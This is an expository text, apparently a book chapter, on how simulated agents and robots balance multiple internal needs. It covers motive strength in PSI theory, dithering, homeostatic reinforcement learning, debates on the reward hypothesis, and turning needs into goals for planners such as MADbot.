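The PSI theory, which Dietrich Dörner and his group at the University of Bamberg developed over some 40 years, includes this chance explicitly. It treats needs as leaking tanks. When an agent combines a need with an action that could satisfy it, the result is a "motive", and the agent follows the strongest one. In a simplified form of the rule, the strength of a motive is

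deficit × weight × expected relief × chance of success

Suppose the household robot's charge is at 0.4 with a set point of 0.9, and tidiness is at 0.5 with a set point of 0.8. The map is up to date.

| Action | Deficit | Weight | Expected relief | Chance of success | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Clean | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Scan the floor | 0 | any | any | any | 0 |

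The robot recharges. Once the battery is at 0.9, its deficit is zero and so is the motive to recharge, so the robot cleans.

Volkmer and Alsabah's implementation makes three additions. First, it sums an action's effects on all the needs, both helpful and harmful. If cleaning is likely to use 0.05 of charge, this contributes 0.5 × 1 × (−0.05) = −0.025 and lowers the strength of cleaning from 0.04 to about 0.02. Cleaning is therefore more attractive when the battery is full. Second, it adds an urgency bonus for opportunities close at hand. If a sock in front of the robot's wheels adds 0.25 to the motive to clean, the strength of cleaning, ignoring the loss of charge, is (0.045 + 0.25) × 0.90 = 0.27, and the robot picks up the sock on its way to the charger.

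The last addition replaces the chance of success with the average of that chance and the agent's general sense of competence, which is one of the agent's needs. This makes a confident agent more willing to try actions that are unlikely to succeed. With competence at 0.2, an action with a 95% chance of success gets a factor of 0.575 and one with a 15% chance gets 0.175, so the safe action has more than three times the weight. With competence at 0.8, the factors are 0.875 and 0.475, and the safe action has less than twice the weight.

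The simplified product leaves out how long an action takes. It also counts relief that the agent can't use. When the battery is only 0.1 short, charging by 0.5 is worth no more than charging by 0.1, but the product rates it higher. A low chance of success can also make the agent neglect a vital need. If the charger is behind a door that is usually locked and the chance of reaching it is only 0.1, the motive to recharge drops to 0.025 and the robot cleans instead. Under Konidaris and Barto's rule, the same difficulty would make charging more pressing. A better calculation would measure how much the robot improves its chance of reaching the charger by setting off now instead of later.

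A precedence rule of this kind also can't correct for poor choices about how actions affect needs. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents needed to avoid pain (weight 3), to eat (weight 2) and to have company, certainty and a feeling of competence (weight 1 each). Some began with every need satisfied except competence. Because the designers had made a successful attack the largest source of competence, these agents attacked their neighbours. The attacks then left them with less company and exposed them to pain, and they began healing one another. The rule worked as intended, but once the more important needs were satisfied, the agents were free to pursue competence in a harmful way.

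### Dithering

An agent may also switch between needs too often. Suppose an animal loses 0.01 of food and 0.01 of water at every step, and a bite or a sip takes one step and restores 0.05. The food and water are ten steps apart. If both levels are at 0.60 when the animal takes a bite, food rises to 0.64 and water falls to 0.59. Water now has the larger deficit, so an animal that always serves the largest deficit leaves for the water after one bite. It takes one sip there and turns back for food.

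Each round trip takes 22 steps, so the animal loses 0.22 of both food and water and gains back only 0.05 of each. If both levels start at 1, one of them reaches zero at step 125. With the same needs, food and water, an animal that stays until it is full eats for about seven steps at a time, and neither level falls below about 0.73.

This behaviour, called dithering, is dangerous only if switching drains a lot of the animal's reserves. The grass and water in the sheep's world were two moves apart, each move drained 0.001 and each mouthful restored 0.1, so a sheep could have switched after every mouthful and thrived.

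The most common remedy is a selection threshold, a margin by which another need must exceed the current one before the agent switches. Volkmer and Alsabah found that a margin of 0.02 in the strength of a motive was enough for their agents, but the right margin depends on how much the agent loses by switching. If the animal in the example applies a margin of 0.02 to its deficits, it takes only two bites per visit and still starves. With a margin of 0.16, it takes seven or eight and survives. With a margin of 0.9, it stays with the food until its water is below 0.1 and dies on the way to the water.

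Latching is a firmer commitment, in which the agent stays with a need until it is satisfied, whatever happens to the others. This prevents dithering but can waste effort. If a child carried the household robot into another room when it was at 0.78 on its way to 0.80, a latched robot would travel back for the last 0.02. Philipp Rohlfshagen and Joanna Bryson, in *Flexible Latching* (2010), proposed that an agent should keep its latch while it works undisturbed but compare its needs again after an interruption. The robot would then notice the toys in its new room. In their simulations, this made agents much more efficient at handling competing needs and required very little extra code.

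Simon had described the same two requirements in more general terms in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He treated the mind as a processor that can do only one thing at a time but has to serve many needs. Such a processor must be able to end goals, so that no single need occupies it indefinitely, and to interrupt them when something urgent comes up. Simon identified interruption with emotion. Fear, for example, would make an animal stop eating when a predator appears. The same tension affects how firmly an agent should commit to a plan, which a later section covers.

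An agent can also avoid dithering by looking further ahead. Berto and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, agents that made long-term decisions balanced several needs and did better in the long run than agents that made short-term decisions, which put one need first. An agent that has learned what it loses by making the ten-step walk has a reason to take another bite before leaving, even without a threshold.

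### One learner or several

Moerland and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to learn about its needs from experience. The designer can include the level of every need in the agent's state and have it learn one general set of action values, or include only the strongest drive and have it learn a different set for each drive.

Zack Dulberg, Rachit Dubey and colleagues compared two kinds of simulated agent in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023). Both had to keep several internal quantities at their set points by moving between resources in a grid world. One kind had a single neural network, which learned from one combined measure of success. The other had a separate network for each need. Each network scored the possible actions for its own need, and the agent added up the scores and took the action with the highest total.

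The agents with separate networks explored more without any extra incentive, coped better when the environment changed and were better at keeping their needs under control as the number of needs grew. They probably explored more because different needs become urgent at different times. When water runs short, the water network has the most influence and leads the agent to places it would not visit for food. Each network also has a simpler task, because it doesn't have to represent every combination of needs.

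An agent with a separate learner for each need still has to decide which need comes first. Adding up the learners' scores is a weighted sum, so many mild preferences can outweigh one desperate need. Strannegård and colleagues also learn separate values for each need but avoid this problem by choosing actions by the minimum across needs. Both methods can be too optimistic, because each learner estimates the value of an action as if it would control every later step. If a room offers either a meal or a drink but not both, the food learner's estimate includes the meal and the water learner's includes the drink, so the agent overestimates what it will get by going in.

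## Needs and scalar reward

A designer can turn a set of needs into a scalar reward by rewarding the agent whenever its drive falls. Any standard learning algorithm can then use that reward. Whether this works for every set of needs depends on how the designer wants to rank them and on what the agent can observe about itself.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin call their version of this idea homeostatic reinforcement learning. They treat the agent's need levels as a point in a space with one dimension per need. The set points are another point in that space, and the drive measures how far apart the two are:

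D = (d₁ⁿ + d₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the deficits, and n and m are the same parameters as in the formula for a single need. When the agent acts and its levels change, its reward is

r = drive before − drive after

The reward is positive if the drive falls and negative if it rises. The agent then learns as it would from any other reward, except that its state includes its need levels as well as its surroundings.

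Because of the root in the formula, a deficit in one need reduces the reward for meeting another. Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and a bite of food reduces an animal's food deficit from 0.5 to 0.4. If the animal isn't thirsty, the reward is 0.09. The reward falls to 0.057 if the animal has a water deficit of 0.5, and to 0.022 if the water deficit is 0.9. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in real animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour. If the drive were a sum of squared deficits, the reward would be 0.09 however thirsty the animal was.

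Combining needs with learning also lets an agent act before a deficit appears, which a simple thermostat can't do. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which rats received the same cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without the ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent likewise learned to warm itself at the cue, because this kept it closer to its set point over the following day.

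### Why seeking this reward means seeking stability

The discounted return from homeostatic reward is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

where D₀ is the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. Every later drive appears twice. D₁, for instance, appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms in this way gives

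G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, so if γ is below 1, the policy with the highest return also has the lowest discounted sum of later drives. This is how Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and seeking stability are equivalent. They prove it for paths that end at the set point, but it also holds for endless paths on which the drive stays within some limit. If an episode ends after w steps with some drive left over, γ^w times that drive is also subtracted from the return.

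The table compares three paths from a starting drive of 9.

| Drive at each step | Rewards | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 9, 4, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1 | 8.51 | 9 |
| 9, 100, 0, 0 | −91, 100, 0 | −1 | 9 |

For the second path, the identity gives 9 − 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 1) = 8.51, which equals the sum of the discounted rewards. Without discounting, all three paths return 9, even though an agent on the third comes close to disaster. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable.

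That conclusion depends on rewarding changes in drive. If the designer instead penalises the agent at every step by the drive itself, the undiscounted totals for the three paths are 0, −5 and −100, so the agent has a reason to avoid the third path without any discounting. Yoshida and colleagues, in their 2025 review, note that homeostatic reward is related to reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The relation becomes clear if the reward for one step is split in two:

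r = −(1 − γ) × drive after + (drive before − γ × drive after)

The first part is a small penalty for the remaining drive. The second part sums to D₀ over the whole path whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, but it gives the agent immediate feedback on whether a step helped.

The agent also doesn't have to lower its drive at every step. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps clear an infection. With γ at 0.9, the drive path 4, 5, 0, 0 has a discounted return of 3.5, compared with 1 for a path that falls from 4 to 3 and stays there.

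### Loopholes in the reward

The return can never exceed the starting drive, so an agent that can reset its own need levels can't gain by creating needs in order to satisfy them. A robot given an ordinary reward for each toy it put away could get more reward by tipping out the toy box and tidying up again. With homeostatic reward, tipping out the box loses as much reward as tidying up again gains, and discounting leaves the robot slightly worse off overall. If its drive goes 4, 0, 4, 0, its return is 3.64, compared with 4 if it had tidied once and stopped.

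This protection disappears if the designer rewards falls in drive but ignores rises. The same path then returns 7.24, and further cycles add more.

Adding an ordinary reward to the homeostatic one can also weaken satiation. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus, T, for every helping. If the drive is the squared deficit and each helping adds K to the level, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K. With a bonus of 0.02 and helpings of 0.1, the agent behaves as if its set point were 0.1 higher. It overeats but still stops, because the penalty for a surplus keeps growing. If the deficit is one-sided, a surplus carries no penalty, so even a tiny bonus gives the agent a reason to keep eating indefinitely.

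### Combining several needs in one reward

A designer can convert any fixed need system into a single reward, provided that the agent observes its need levels. The reward depends only on the levels before and after each step. "Fixed" means that the set points, the weights and the rule for combining deficits stay the same, or change only in ways that the agent's state records. The rule can be a sum, but it can also be something else, such as setting the drive equal to the largest deficit, which rewards the agent for reducing whichever deficit is largest.

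A reader of *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, illustrates this with slot machines. Suppose the odds on three machines change without warning. A player will do badly after each change until they adapt, and a light showing the current odds would help. Now suppose the odds are fixed and the machines pay out food, friendship and rest, but the player's bodily needs change without their noticing. The player has the same problem, and a sense of hunger would help in the same way as the light. For learning, a need level is one more fact about the world that affects the reward.

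Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, tested such a reward on a simulated four-legged animal that needed two nutrients, "red" and "blue". The animal had eight joints and lived in a walled field with ten balls of each kind of food. It sensed its posture, the direction and distance of the food, and its two nutrient levels. The set point for both levels was 0, and the animal died if either went below −1 or above 1. Each level fell by 0.00015 every 0.05-second step, and each ball raised the matching level by 0.1, enough to offset about 33 seconds of decline. An animal that started at its set points and never ate would have died in about five and a half minutes.

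The drive was the sum of the two squared deviations, and the reward was 100 times the fall in drive, minus small penalties for effort and poor posture. The animal received no reward for walking or approaching food. After 500 rounds of training, each with up to 300,000 steps, it had learned to walk and choose the food that supplied whichever nutrient it lacked.

Yoshida and colleagues then made it impossible to satisfy both needs. They gave every ball the same fixed mixture of nutrients, so that an animal eating enough of one nutrient got too much or too little of the other. Biologists have observed three kinds of compromise in this situation, and the simulated animals reproduced all three with the same reward, depending on how their bodies processed food:

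- When the two nutrients were independent, the animals came as close as possible to both targets combined.
- When a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, they ate until the surplus and the shortage were about equal.
- When one nutrient had no effect on the animal's state, they ate until they had enough of the other.

In a further experiment, Yoshida and colleagues trained new animals with the two nutrients weighted at ratios from 1:1 to 16:1. As the weights became more unequal, the behaviour moved from the first kind of compromise towards the third.

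These experiments show that an agent can learn to move, find food and balance two needs from one number alone. But they included no agent trained on an ordinary reward, such as a fixed amount per ball, so they don't show that homeostatic reward works better. The averages also leave out animals that died during a test, which probably makes the regulation look more reliable than it was.

In an earlier simulation, Keramati and Gutkin tested whether an agent has to come close to death to learn that a large deficit is bad. Their agent began 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and could move its level up or down by one unit at a time. In a million trials it was never more than 40 units from the set point, because a randomly moving agent usually turns back before it gets far, and each punished step makes it less likely to go that way again. Among 100,000 such agents, each with 1,500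 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. However, these agents could undo any step, while a robot that drives down a flight of stairs may be too damaged to learn from it.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. If this is always true, needs can only be a way of computing a reward.

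In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton further claimed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. One of their examples is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. They acknowledged that agents can have several objectives, but argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them.

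*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. Suppose an animal can have a food level of 1 and a water level of 0, the reverse, or 0.4 of each. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise scores 0.4, while at least one extreme scores 0.5 or more. No choice of weights makes the compromise best, although it may be the only option that keeps the animal alive.

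This is a good objection to a weighted sum of levels, but homeostatic reward can avoid it by squaring the deficits before adding them, which still gives a single number. With set points of 1, the drive is 1 for either extreme and 0.72 for the compromise, so the agent chooses the compromise.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

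- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
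- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The factor in the last one is the discount, which may differ from step to step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly finds that rational preferences may require a second signal that multiplies later rewards, unless the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom.

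With only the first four conditions, a suitable reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far, and calculating it could require a perfect memory. Need levels help with this. A battery's charge, for example, summarises its whole history of charging and use, so an agent that can read the charge doesn't have to remember that history.

Needs can fail the completeness condition if they are incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't represent such goals and recommends being open to other ways of describing them. Incomparable options differ from equally good ones, where a small improvement to one makes it the better option. If justice and mercy are incomparable in some situation, slightly more mercy may not settle the matter. A robot that has to act will still choose, but a single reward would misrepresent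 the reason for its choice.

### Strict rankings and the worst-off need

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent with several rewards and a rule for combining their expected returns. They prove that a single reward can rank every policy in the same order as the rule does only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes four natural precedence rules for needs: ranking objectives strictly, protecting the worst-off objective, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective once another is high enough.

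An example with the worst-off rule shows why. Suppose one policy gives an agent expected returns of 1 for food and 0 for water, and another gives 0 for food and 1 for water. A third policy tosses a coin at the start to choose between them, so its expected returns are 0.5 for food and 0.5 for water. The worst-off rule ranks the third policy first because its lowest expected return is 0.5, compared with 0 for each of the others. Under a single reward, the third policy's expected return is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

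This is consistent with the earlier claim that a designer can reward an agent for helping its worst-off need, because there are two ways to protect that need. Skalse and Abate's version takes the lowest of the expected returns, which favours the coin toss. The other version takes the lowest need level at each moment and then averages over the possible outcomes. It gives the toss no advantage, because the agent is certain to lack either food or water afterwards. The second version seems the better choice for an agent that has to stay alive, and an ordinary reward can express it if the agent's state includes the need levels.

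Skalse and Abate also require the single reward to match the ranking of every policy, including bad ones. The problem is much easier if the reward only has to rank the right policy highest. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* gives such a reward for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state: +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. But the designer would already have to know the right policy. Skalse and Abate also point out that learning agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones.

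A strict ranking of needs fails Bowling and colleagues' continuity condition. Suppose the household robot ranks its battery strictly above the tidiness of the room. The best outcome is a charged battery and a tidy room, the middle one is a charged battery and a messy room, and the worst is a flat battery. The robot would rather have the middle outcome for certain than accept even the smallest chance of a flat battery to get a tidy room. So no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one, but continuity requires that there be one.

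Large weights can imitate a strict ranking when the robot knows what its actions will do. If both deficits are whole percentages, the designer can set

drive = 101 × battery deficit + tidiness deficit

One point of battery then outweighs all 100 points of tidiness. This imitation of a strict ranking fails under uncertainty. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a point of battery adds only 0.101 to the expected drive, so the robot accepts that risk to gain one point of tidiness. Under a strict ranking, it would refuse. Accepting such risks is probably an advantage in practice, because a robot with a strict ranking would spend all day reducing tiny risks to its battery and never tidy anything.

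Some needs concern what the agent could do, such as always being able to reach a charger. Skalse and Abate call these "modal" tasks and prove that an ordinary reward typically can't express them either. A designer who knows the building could give the robot a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest charger and use that distance as the need level, but this replaces the original need with an approximation.

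### Hidden levels and changing weights

An agent that can't observe its need levels receives different rewards for the same action in what looks like the same situation. If the household robot can't read its battery, a minute on the charger sometimes reduces its drive and sometimes does nothing, and the robot learns only the average reward. It can partly make up for this by remembering how long ago it last charged. The single reward still exists, but the agent lacks the information to maximise it. Keramati and Gutkin assume in their model that the agent observes its internal state perfectly, and they suggest that relaxing this assumption might help explain disorders such as anorexia.

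If the agent can observe changes in the weights, the designer can include the current weights in its state, but the reward also has to account for the changes. Suppose a designer gives food a weight of 2 in the morning and 1 in the evening, and uses the same weight to calculate the drive before and after each step. An agent that reduces its food deficit by 0.5 in the morning receives a reward of 1, but loses only 0.5 when the deficit grows back in the evening. It gains 0.5 every day without being any better fed, so its total reward can grow without limit. To prevent this, the designer should calculate each drive with the weights that apply at that moment. Doubling the weight overnight then raises the drive by 0.5, and the resulting loss of reward cancels the gain.

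If the weights change in a way the agent can't observe, or to values it never encountered in training, its policy may be out of date. Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate rewards make it easier to adapt. An agent that learns about each objective separately can prepare for other priorities while pursuing its present ones. With only the combined reward, it couldn't tell how much each objective contributed.

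### Salt appetite and immediate revaluation

Animals can change their priorities quickly. In an experiment that Millidge discusses, rodents that had always disliked a very salty solution began to seek it as soon as they became short of salt, although they had never been short of it before. An agent that learned only from the rewards for past actions would have kept avoiding the solution until it had tried it while short of salt.

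Millidge explains this by proposing that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds them up using weights that depend on the body's needs. Suppose an animal has learned that drinking the solution is worth 0.3 for its sodium level and −0.1 for taste. When the animal has plenty of sodium, the weight on sodium is 0 and the total is −0.1, so it avoids the solution. If a shortage raises the weight to 1, the total becomes 0.2 and the animal drinks, with no further learning. For this to work, the animal must have learned about the sodium in the solution when it didn't need any.

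When the weights change, the method doesn't necessarily find the best policy for the new weights, because each value estimates what will follow if the agent keeps behaving as it did before. The agent can still use the new totals to improve on its old policy.

Several readers of *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* disagreed with the explanation. One suggested that the animal imagines the salty taste and how it would feel, which would be planning with a model of the world. Millidge replied that parts of the brain below the cortex can control such a basic response alone, so it seems unlikely to require planning. His essay had already argued that a simpler mechanism must exist, because insects adjust what they seek to their needs without a cortex. The salt experiment is consistent with both accounts, and in both the animal has learned what salt does separately from how much it currently wants salt.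 An agent with a single reward could do the same if it had a good enough model of how its actions affect its needs, so separate needs make immediate revaluation easier but aren't required for it.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) applied homeostatic reward to the same appetite. The simulated rats had one need, for sodium, and every 15 seconds they chose to drink one of two salt solutions or nothing. They estimated from the taste how much sodium each solution would provide. When short of sodium, they came to prefer sodium chloride to potassium chloride, but chose sodium chloride and lithium chloride about equally often, each with a probability of around 0.4. Real rats short of sodium also drink both, apparently because lithium tastes like sodium.

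The match with real behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because Duriez and colleagues adjusted the model to reproduce the rats' low preference for potassium and assumed from the start that sodium and lithium taste the same. The model also does not fully explain the sudden change in behaviour. A shortage makes the taste of sodium rewarding at once, but the simulated rats still learned which solution to choose over repeated trials.

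Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals were also slow to adapt when a food's nutrients changed. They had learned to look for blue balls when they lacked the blue nutrient. In some tests, the blue balls contained mostly the red nutrient, and the animals ate far too much of it. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that this was a habit from training. The animals could respond to a change in their own nutrient levels, because they had experienced many levels, but they didn't update their policy when the food changed.

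### Explaining an agent's choices

Separate needs can make an agent's behaviour easier to understand. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent with a single reward can explain an action only by reporting what it perceived and stating that the action maximised its reward. An agent with several objectives can also report how it traded them off and what it would have done with other priorities. If the household robot leaves a messy room to charge its battery, its owner can check the deficit and weight for each need. If the robot is being too cautious, the owner can lower the weight on the battery.

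This works only if the robot uses those numbers to make its decisions. If a designer compiles the needs into one reward and trains a neural network on it, the owner can still read the need levels, but the network may have learned to respond to them in ways nobody intended. In the blue balls example, the levels showed that the animals had too much of the red nutrient, but only a study of their training explained why they kept eating it. An agent that keeps a separate value estimate for each need is easier to inspect, since its owner can see which estimate favoured the action.

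### Where reward comes from

A video game gives its player points, but an animal gets no such score from its environment. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox". The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal has to work out for itself whether it is good. In their view, it does so using set points, and its reward is its progress towards them.

Juechems and Summerfield extend this to human goals, which they treat as set points that people learn. A student choosing a career can't compare every possible future, so she decides to become a lawyer and then judges smaller choices, such as whether to study or see friends, by whether they bring her closer to that goal. They also mention taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when working longer would pay especially well.

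In one experiment, participants ran a virtual zoo and chose between offers of lions and elephants. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended about equally on the size of each offer and on which animal they were shorter of, as a model with two needs predicts. However, the payment rule made balance profitable, so a person who only wanted to maximise money would also have kept the zoo balanced.

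This account does not explain all behaviour. Animals keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, and people take another bite of dessert when they are full. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some actions. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and they leave social rewards and novelty for future work.

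Evolution presumably supplied the basic set points in animals. In a robot, the designer has to choose them, along with the weights and the shape of the drive, so a designer who uses needs still has to decide what the robot should value. Needs make that decision easier when the designer knows the robot better than its future surroundings, as in Romero and colleagues' design method.

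## From a need to a goal and a plan

A robot whose battery is at 0.30 has a reason to act but nothing yet to plan for. A designer can get from the deficit to an action by compiling the need into a reward and letting the robot learn by trial and error. Alternatively, the robot can turn the deficit into an explicit goal, such as being docked at the charger in the hall, and pass it to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. (A language model can also act as the planner, as a later section describes.)

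### What a goal adds

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) starts from two properties of goals. One is that goals guide behaviour rationally, which habits may not. Experimenters can tell the two apart by moving the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it was probably pursuing a goal, and if it keeps going there, it was following a habit.

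Goals also combine with each other and with new knowledge. A runner with the goals "run the Boston marathon" and "avoid injury" will lengthen her practice runs gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

Behaviours don't combine as well as goals do. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that knows the best route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best route for the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals and then plan a new route. An agent that adds up action scores from a separate learner for each need could make the same mistake.

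In classical planning, a goal is a test that every state either passes or fails. If the goal is "the red mug is in the cupboard", the planner can stop when it reaches a state that passes, and it can also search backwards from the goal. The last action has to be putting the mug in the cupboard, which requires the robot to be holding the mug and the cupboard to be open, so these become subgoals. A robot with ten possible actions has a million possible six-step sequences, but a backward search only considers actions that bring about something still missing.

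Grouping steps can save even more work. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) describes an agent that needs $10 to enter a club and earns $1 each time it completes a job with three parts. If it plans each part separately, earning the money takes 30 steps, and there are 3³⁰ possible sequences, or about 200 trillion. If it can also treat the whole job as one step, earning the money takes ten steps, and there are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million.

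A robot can also report an explicit goal, and its owner can change it. If the robot reports "I am going to the hall to charge", its owner can reply that the hall charger is broken.

Abel and Ho separate the form of a goal from its meaning, which is the behaviour it favours. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean roughly the same thing, but the second is easier to plan for, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Similarly, "have no battery deficit" and "be docked in the hall until the charge reaches 0.80" lead to the same behaviour in a flat with one charger, but only the second specifies a place to go. If the charger breaks, the two goals no longer mean the same thing, and the robot has to return to the original need and form another goal from it.

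The robot also judges from the need how urgent the goal is and when to adopt it again. A designer could write a goal that leaves the method as open as a need does, such as "the charge is at least 0.80, by any means". But this goal only restates the set point as a test, and the robot still has to find a way to pass it.

### MADbot: a threshold creates a goal

MADbot (Motivated And Goal Directed Robot) is a system that creates new goals while it carries out a plan. Coddington's *Motivations for MADbot* explains it using a Mars rover that photographs objects for a science team. The rover has several "motivations", each with a value and an importance. Each motivation monitors part of the rover's state, such as its battery charge, free storage space, the time since its last panoramic picture or the distance travelled since it last checked its position. When a motivation's value crosses a threshold,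 the system creates a goal and the planner adapts the current plan to include it.

In Coddington's example, the rover starts with 100 units of charge and two goals from the science team, to photograph objectives 2 and 3. By the time it has photographed objective 2, it has gone 116 units of time without taking a panoramic picture. This exceeds the threshold of 100, so the system creates the goal of having one. The rover takes the picture and sets off for objective 3. When it arrives at waypoint 3, its charge is 30, below the threshold of 40, so the system creates a goal to recharge.

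The example shows a weakness of this method. The rover has just left waypoint 5, which has a charger, but its charge there was exactly 40, so it had no goal to recharge. The planner could not predict the problem because this version has no information about how much charge each action uses. The same problem is about to occur with the rover's position. The rover can check its position at waypoint 3, but it has travelled only 58 units since its last check and the threshold is 60. Whichever way it goes next, it will cross the threshold just after leaving waypoint 3.

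Coddington points out that the rover may run out of charge after the system creates the goal but before the rover achieves it. The planner makes this more likely because it often puts new goals at the end of the plan. If the rover photographed objective 3 first, it would have 15 units of charge left but would need 20 to return to waypoint 5 the way it came. Coddington suggests more cautious thresholds, or making the planner deal with such goals sooner. A threshold of 45 would have been enough here, because the rover would have recharged at waypoint 5.

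### Learning which goals satisfy a need

MADbot's designers specified in advance which goal each motivation should create. Romero and colleagues wanted robots to learn this for themselves. Their robot has a separate drive for each need. When it reaches a situation and one of its drives falls, it links that situation to the drive as a goal. Situations it has to pass through on the way become subgoals. When the drive rises again, the linked goals become active. The robot rules out any that do not apply in its present surroundings and pursues the most active one that remains.

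To reach a goal, the robot estimates the expected utility of each situation. Romero and colleagues define this as the probability of reaching the goal from that situation, multiplied by the goal's utility, which depends on how much the drive changes when the robot reaches the goal. Expected utility rises along the paths that lead to the goal, so the robot can choose actions that increase it.

At first, the robot doesn't know what will satisfy its needs, so the designers also give it drives to seek novelty and to learn how to produce effects. In one run, it hit an orange block by accident. Moving the block became a temporary goal, and the robot practised until it could push the block reliably. The goal then became inactive, but the robot kept the skill for later use.

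In another experiment, a two-armed robot assembled blocks at a table. It had drives to complete the assembly, to satisfy the people who came to inspect or collect the pieces, and to have enough light for its cameras. The designers gave the most weight to light. As the room grew darker, the robot interrupted its work, sometimes while a person was waiting, to press the button that turned on a lamp. When they gave assembly more weight than light, the robot put together only two pieces before it became too dark to continue.

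Romero and colleagues then removed the button. The next time the light ran low, the robot asked a person for help, and the person turned on the lamp. The robot met the same need through a different goal, but it didn't have to find a new one because both goals were already linked to the drive. The robot faced a harder case when the table ran out of pieces and none of its known goals was possible. Romero and colleagues report that the exploratory drives then took over until the robot found a new goal that it could link to its task.

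### The household robot, from falling charge to finished goal

The household robot can use both methods. Suppose it creates a charging goal when its battery falls to 0.40 and stops charging at 0.80. As before, it loses 0.01 of charge per minute away from the charger and gains 0.05 per minute on it.

| Time | Charge | Active goal | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 0.45 | All toys are in the box | Picks up toys |
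| 14:05 | 0.40 | Docked in the hall, with charge at 0.80 | Puts down a toy and leaves for the hall |
| 14:10 | 0.35 | Docked in the hall, with charge at 0.80 | Finds the door shut and goes round through the kitchen |
| 14:15 | 0.30 | Docked in the hall, with charge at 0.80 | Docks |
| 14:25 | 0.80 | All toys are in the box | Returns to the toys |

At 14:05, the robot checks what has relieved this need before and finds the hall charger. The planner works backwards from being docked. To dock, the robot has to be in the hall with an empty gripper, so it puts down the toy it is holding. It suspends the goal about the toys but keeps it in memory.

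The shut door blocks the planned route, but the robot can still reach its goal, so the planner finds another route. If the robot had found the charger dead, it would have had to give up the goal too, but the need would have remained. It could then have adopted a different goal, such as getting its owner to plug in the charger. At 14:25, the robot's state passes the test for the goal, so the robot withdraws the goal and goes back to the toys. It has no charging goal for the next 40 minutes.

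### Maintenance goals

The nearest explicit equivalent of a need is a maintenance goal, such as "the charge never falls below 40". Coddington describes a second version of MADbot that works similarly. Its planner models how each action affects resources such as charge and storage, and may only use actions that keep them within their limits, rather than waiting for a resource to cross a threshold before creating a goal. With 40 units of charge at waypoint 5, the rover would have to recharge before driving to waypoint 3, because otherwise it would arrive with 30.

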